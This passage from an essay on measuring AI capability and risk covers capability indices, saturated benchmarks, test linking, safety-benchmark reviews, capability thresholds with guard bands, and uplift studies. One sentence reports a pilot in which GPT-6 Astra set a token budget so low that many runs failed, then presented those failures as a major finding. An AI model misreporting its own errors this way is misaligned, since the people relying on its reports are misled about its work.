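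Human times also depend on who is timed. If newcomers to a piece of software took three times as long as its maintainers on every task, using their times would triple every horizon and leave the ratios between horizons unchanged, but if they took twice as long on short tasks and five times as long on long ones, the ratios would change too. Tasks that take people a long time also aren't always hard for a machine. A person would need days to multiply ten thousand pairs of numbers, which a computer does almost instantly, so a set of mostly routine tasks would give longer horizons than a set that required judgement.

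The two scales agree fairly well with each other. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of METR's horizon on about 60% of the models with both figures, then checked it on the rest and got an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks had a median of 0.62. Their formula, with t in minutes, is:

t = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. The gap between the two models is thus 1.05 units on one scale and a factor of 48 on the other. METR and Ho and colleagues both found signs of faster progress from 2024, but *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both findings, since developers and benchmark designers respond to each other. Both scales also rely largely on tasks with clear, checkable answers, where recent training methods work best.

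METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, with more long ones. The method needs long tasks because it can't measure a horizon for a system that solves nearly everything in the set, but timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, which is much longer than the tasks used for the original estimates. Epoch AI says that when it launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the rise from GPT-5's 150 to 166 would mean a ninefold increase in the horizon, but the rule describes older models and would need to be checked on the new ones.

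### What one number hides

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

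A gap of 17 percentage points between two systems is weak evidence of how much human time either would save. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round with 11 tasks, in which a score was the share of rubric items that a model's output met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but all of their outputs would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them. The items a model misses may also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing.

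The gap is also not very precise if the November round was of similar size. If the difference between two systems varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error with 11 tasks is about 17 points. There is still good reason to expect some gap, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, while the work at Epoch AI included designing graphics and planning research. Two systems can get the same score on an index built from benchmarks and still differ on work of that kind.

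Systems with similar overall scores can also have different strengths within the benchmarks. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Based on these figures, a software company and a mathematics department should rank the two systems differently. A partial order would leave such a pair unranked, as with NIST's measurement trees.

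Results still depend on the choice of tasks when systems are tested on real work instead of benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak at software engineering. Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra at Epoch AI's work. Both results can be right because the tasks come from different populations.

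### Comparing systems that get everything right

Scores near 100% cause a different problem. Suppose two systems solve 198 and 199 of 200 questions. Their log-odds are 4.6 and 5.3, a gap of 0.7 that comes from a single question. Evaluators usually respond by writing harder questions, which takes time, and they then have to link the new questions to the old scale again.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looks for differences in how systems reach correct answers. The study, whose contributors include LASR Labs and the UK's AISI, simulated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, the researchers took seven or eight earlier models as references and eight newer models as test cases. They counted a question as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. They then tried to predict each newer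 model's ability on the remaining, harder questions using only transcripts of correct solutions to the saturated ones. They estimated the target abilities with IRT, holding item difficulties fixed from one half-year to the next.

The best method used a language model to compare pairs of transcripts and judge which came from the more capable system. Across 16 new models, its mean squared error was 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit of ability. A baseline that used only the saturated scores had a mean squared error 5.3 times as large. Scoring transcripts one at a time gave 1.01 and using simple features such as length gave 0.86, but neither was significantly better than the baseline.

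This is good evidence that correct answers contain information about capability, but the factor of 5.3 overstates how well the method works, because the baseline assigns every new model the average ability of the older ones, and new models are usually better. A baseline that added the typical half-year gain would be harder to beat and also wouldn't need transcripts.

The method also depends on seeing the models' reasoning in the transcripts. Without it, the method's error rose from 0.27 to 0.94 in science and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Several developers of closed models don't provide full reasoning, so outsiders may be unable to use the method on those models, where it matters most.

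The reliability of pairwise judging also varied over time. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten historical tests. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. This is a failure of measurement invariance, because the relation between a transcript and the capability behind it changed when developers began to train models differently. An evaluator who has only saturated questions couldn't detect such a change, because that requires results on harder questions.

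### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can almost always calculate a link between two tests. US colleges use a published table to compare scores on the SAT and the ACT, two admissions exams with different content. The table matches scores that are about equally common among students who took both, but an applicant with a given SAT score may still do much better or worse on the ACT than the matched score.

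Suppose one laboratory reports that system A solves 60% of the laboratory's hacking exercises, and another reports that system B solves 45% of a different set. Before linking the results, an evaluator must check that both tests measure the same construct. If one tests the ability to find unknown flaws and the other the ability to exploit known ones, a link would only describe how the two skills have correlated in past systems.

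The exercises also have to represent the same population of tasks. Two sets can both test finding flaws, but one may consist of puzzles from student competitions and the other of real business software. Elicitation has to match too, including tools, number of attempts and token budget. If B had a tenth of A's token budget, its lower score might reflect the budget alone, and adjusting for the difficulty of the exercises would not correct that. Elicitation may differ only when the aim is to compare complete products as their developers supply them.

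Finally, the evaluator has to test for invariance by running several systems from different developers through both tests. Suppose the evaluator runs five systems and both tests have a slope of 1. Three systems from one developer have log-odds 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 lower on the second laboratory's test, while two from another developer have log-odds only 0.1 and 0.2 lower. If B resembles the first group, its 45% is equivalent to about 69% on the first laboratory's test, so B is stronger than A. If B resembles the second group, the equivalent is about 49%, so A is stronger. Using the average of all five gaps gives 61%, which wrongly suggests a tie in either case. When the gaps disagree like this, the evaluator should run A and B on the same exercises, with the same tools and budget.

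## When is a measurement good enough for a safety decision?

A fair comparison can show that one system is better than another at breaking into computers. A developer deciding whether to release the better one also needs to know how much harm might follow. Engineers estimate this for chemical plants and aircraft by *quantitative risk analysis*, which Perrier hopes to connect to AI evaluation. They define a harmful event and then calculate:

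expected harm per year = probability of the event per use × uses per year × severity

Each of the three inputs needs a range as well as a best estimate. Suppose a chatbot's recommendation leads someone to take a harmful dose of a medicine once in two million conversations. If there are 100 million conversations a year and each case costs $5,000 to treat, the expected cost is 50 × $5,000, or $250,000 a year. If the probability could be five times lower or higher, the cost could be from $50,000 to $1.25 million a year.

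Now suppose the developer knows only that the chatbot gave safe answers to 97% of a benchmark's questions about medicines. The remaining 3% is not the probability of the event, because nobody took any medicine in the test and most real conversations are about something else. The score also doesn't measure how many people use the chatbot or how badly a wrong answer would hurt them.

### No failures in 300 tests

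Even a perfect score is compatible with a lot of harm. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If 300 tests produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

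The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that every failure is detected. If the evaluator wrote 30 situations and reworded each one ten times, and the ten versions always give the same result, there are only 30 independent tests and the limit is 9.5%. If the judge detects only a fifth of failures, 300 clean results give a limit of about 5%.

The most demanding assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the tests left out kinds of use that make up 1% of real use, and nobody knows how the system handles them. In the worst case the system fails on all of them, so the limit roughly doubles, to 2%. If the tests left out 10% of real use, the limit is about 11%, and running more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 10%.

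### What safety benchmarks report

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks to see how far they supply what a risk analysis needs. They define safety broadly, including fairness and privacy. They searched preprints and major machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences by keyword, and kept the papers that introduced a safety benchmark. They coded these in batches until new batches stopped revealing new practices, after about 160 benchmarks, and then added 50 more to make sure.

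For each benchmark, they recorded what kind of risk it covers, how it quantifies probability and severity, and how it connects its scores to the real world. They sorted the risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known, well-understood risks, for example with a fixed list of *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 test for new forms of risks that people already anticipate. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety testers tend to overlook, and two test for failures that nobody has foreseen.

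The benchmarks rarely supply the inputs to a risk calculation. For 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing an industry standard. Just 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Because 68% rely on single-turn interactions, they can't detect a system that manipulates someone gradually over a conversation.

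These percentages describe the sample better than they describe safety benchmarks in general, because Yu and colleagues did not sample randomly and stopped collecting when they had seen enough variety. The five of them divided the coding, and a second person checked each assignment, which is a weaker check than having two people code independently. They treat the exact counts as indicative. Even with a lot of miscoding, 79% would still be a clear majority, but miscoding might explain a difference as small as that between 38% and, say, 45%.

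Yu and colleagues also describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. A designer first replaces an abstract idea, such as safety, with a set of prompts, and then replaces the system's behaviour on those prompts with a number, such as a refusal rate. Either step can go wrong. At the first step, the prompts may differ from real use. One item in BBQ, the bias benchmark, mentions a doctor with a slim patient and an obese one and asks which has had healthy habits recently. People ask very different questions about their own health, so even a perfect score on such items is weak evidence about bias in medical advice. At the second step, a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean that users see half as much harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. Different choices at both steps may help explain why benchmarks with the same safety label often disagree.

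### From a refusal rate to a loss in dollars

Yu and colleagues try to repair part of this chain by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

They take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with the result as a number per million queries. (The paper's own summary table mixes up the last two rows, but its full results agree with the arithmetic here.)

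| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only four percentage points, but the model would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests, because people make them far more often. Weighting refusal rates by how often people make each kind of request therefore improves on the raw score. The weighted score still assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also measures exposure rather than harm, since an answered request for an erotic story counts the same as an answered request for help with an attack.

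To get from exposure to harm, Yu and colleagues work through a copyright example. They estimate the yearly legal cost to a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries:

0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3.65 million × $31,591 ≈ $14,000

Yu and colleagues multiply five rounded factors: the share of copyright-related jailbreaks that succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench, the share of WildChat queries that follow a known jailbreak pattern, the ratio of US copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, the number of queries a year, and a typical award of damages. The result is about $10,000. For a platform with a million daily users, the same calculation gives about $14 million.

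They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that its weakest factor is the share of jailbreaks that concern copyright. Nobody knows that share, so they use the figure for all jailbreaks. If only one in a hundred jailbreaks concerns copyright, the cost falls to $140. The lawsuit ratio is also doubtful, since most people who get a song lyric out of a chatbot will never prompt a takedown notice.

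The last factor, $31,591, is too low for calculating an expected cost. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the middle at $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, that spread makes their ordinary average about 13 times the median, and the expected cost rises from $14,000 to about $180,000. This correction is rough, because the very largest awards may be rarer than a bell curve implies, but it is larger than most of the errors that evaluators worry about in a benchmark score.

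A second example, on American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental health advice, illustrates how much exposure can matter. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of responses fell below a "good" standard for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. But Yu and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. They estimate that the total burden of potential harm, which also counts severity and how far responses fall short, is about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5.

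That total would be useful to a health official deciding where to intervene first, but not to a parent choosing between the two models, because it mostly reflects popularity. Dividing each model's burden by its estimated number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses their order. The difference may not be real, because the AI judge that scored the responses matched an expert exactly on only 23 of 30 sampled items.

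### Thresholds as decision rules

Developers often can't estimate the probability or severity of the worst harms, such as a biological attack. Many instead use *capability thresholds*, which require a developer to take a certain action if a system can do a certain thing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help novices with only a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing the model.

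Such a rule can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the developer restricts a system that is below the threshold, which costs money and keeps useful answers from, for example, biology students. In a miss, the developer releases a dangerous system without the safeguards. If q is the probability that the system is above the threshold, applying the safeguards has the lower expected cost when:

q × cost of a miss > (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

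If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, this holds whenever q is above 5%, so the developer should act on even a fairly small chance that the system has crossed the threshold. OpenAI did something like this in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

Uncertainty matters most near the threshold. Suppose a developer decides that a score of 60% on some test corresponds to the threshold, and a system scores 55%. If the standard uncertainty is 2 points, the chance that the system's true level is above 60% is about 0.6%, and the developer can leave the safeguards off. If the standard uncertainty is 4 points, the chance is about 11%, and the safeguards should go on. Both figures assume normally distributed errors and no prior reason to expect one level over another. Because the score is the same in both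 cases, a report that gives only the score doesn't give the developer enough information to decide.

Metrologists deal with this by setting the line for action below the threshold, and call the gap between the two a *guard band*. To act whenever q is above 5%, the developer has to set the line 1.64 standard uncertainties below the threshold. The table shows how often different lines would lead to mistakes about two systems, with true levels of 62% and 50%.

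| Standard uncertainty | Action line | Misses the system at 62% | False alarm for the system at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 60% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 4 points | 53.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 2 points | 56.7% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

Moving the decision threshold makes one kind of mistake less likely and the other more likely, while better measurement reduces both. But the standard uncertainty also has to include errors that adding questions doesn't reduce, such as weak elicitation, which makes misses more likely.

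The example also assumes that 60% on the test corresponds to the threshold. OpenAI defines the threshold by what a novice could do with the model's help, which doesn't determine a test score. For example, the biochemist Batalis (2026) explains in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol is not direct evidence that it could help a user work out why an experiment failed. Training compute, which some laws use as a threshold, is an even less direct proxy for what a novice could do.

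### What official guidance asks evaluators to state

Governments have only recently begun to agree on how evaluators should produce and report such numbers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from an April 2025 meeting of AI safety researchers, calls for better metrology to make measurements of AI risk precise and repeatable. It is addressed to researchers and does not prescribe what evaluators must report.

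The guidance that NAAIMES completed in July 2026 is much more specific. Before testing, evaluators should state why they are doing the evaluation, precisely define the construct they are measuring, and list what the definition leaves out. They should also explain whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some later outcome.

Evaluators should then record the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards were on, any attempts to get around them, and every change they made to the prompts. They should report results with an interval or standard error. The guidance also advises choosing a statistic that suits the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or a worst-case figure for risk. It warns that automated scoring can distort the choice of construct, because evaluators tend to choose what a machine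 can score.

An evaluator who followed all this would give a safety official a far better number than most benchmarks do. However, the guidance explicitly excludes interpreting results, propensities, red teaming and studies of how much AI helps people, so it does not cover the decision itself. Two institutes in the network go a little further. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes advice from France's INESIA to begin by stating which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or that could leak into training data.

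Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. NAAIMES notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the system and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (others can obtain the same result).

NIST has turned to the studies NAAIMES left out. On 24 November 2026, it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), which announces a draft on measuring *uplift*, the difference that access to an AI system makes to how well people do a task. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so the recommendations may still change.

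Uplift is closer to what OpenAI's threshold describes than a benchmark score is, because uplift studies include novices. In a typical study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system and compare the results. The measured uplift depends on who takes part, what the comparison group may use, how long everyone has and what counts as success, so a report has to state all four. For example, a comparison group with a search engine is much harder to outperform than one with only a textbook.

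Uplift studies are expensive, and small ones leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with an AI system and 20 of 100 complete it with web search alone. The uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 22. This result is consistent with the system giving no help and with it doubling the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 6 and 14 points, but few AI developers could recruit and supervise 2,000 novices before each release.

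### Too slow, or too precise?

Cost and delay are the most practical objections to formal measurement. Developers release new models every few months, and a careful uplift study or validation can take longer, so its results may describe a system that few people still use.

INESIA's advice partly answers this objection. If a system scores 20% on a quick test and the threshold corresponds to 60%, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the standard uncertainty is 2 points or 4. An evaluator can save the slow, expensive work for systems near the threshold, or for cases where the quick test could easily have missed something. Some of the most useful steps are also quick. Writing down the event, the population of uses and the result that would change the decision might take an afternoon. The objection is stronger for uplift studies, which take longer. A developer may have to act on a proxy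 with a wide guard band while the study runs.

Others worry about false precision. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that probabilistic risk assessment may not suit AI, because failures arise from interactions between systems, people and institutions rather than from parts that break at a known rate. A calculated probability could then reassure people without good reason. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers there treat such estimates as approximate. The engineers use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety factors and qualitative analysis.

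The comparison with aviation is only partly convincing, since aircraft engineers have decades of accident records and AI evaluators have few records. Yu and colleagues also propose treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk, but this doesn't fit their own calculations. They multiply those rates by prevalence because a benchmark made of jailbreaks will usually produce far more failures per query than ordinary use.

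Still, giving a wide range is a better response to false precision than giving no estimate. Suppose each of the five factors in the copyright example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, independently of the others. The product could then be wrong by a factor of about 12, so the $14,000 estimate becomes a range of about $1,200 to $160,000. If the company could easily absorb $160,000, this range is precise enough for its decision. Otherwise, it should find out which factor contributes most to the range, and it will probably learn more from studying what its users ask for than from running another benchmark.

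The main argument for formal measurement is that people already use evaluation scores to make decisions. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help US government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An official who clears a model because of its score on such a test makes assumptions about exposure and severity, even if nobody states them, and writing them down lets other people dispute them.

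This argument justifies stating the assumptions, but not inventing a number for every one. For a legal cost, an evaluator can find data on most of the factors. For an engineered pandemic, the probability might be uncertain by a factor of a million, and a single expected value would mostly reflect the choices of whoever picked the inputs. In that case, it is more honest to use a threshold with a wide guard band, which requires only a judgement that a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.
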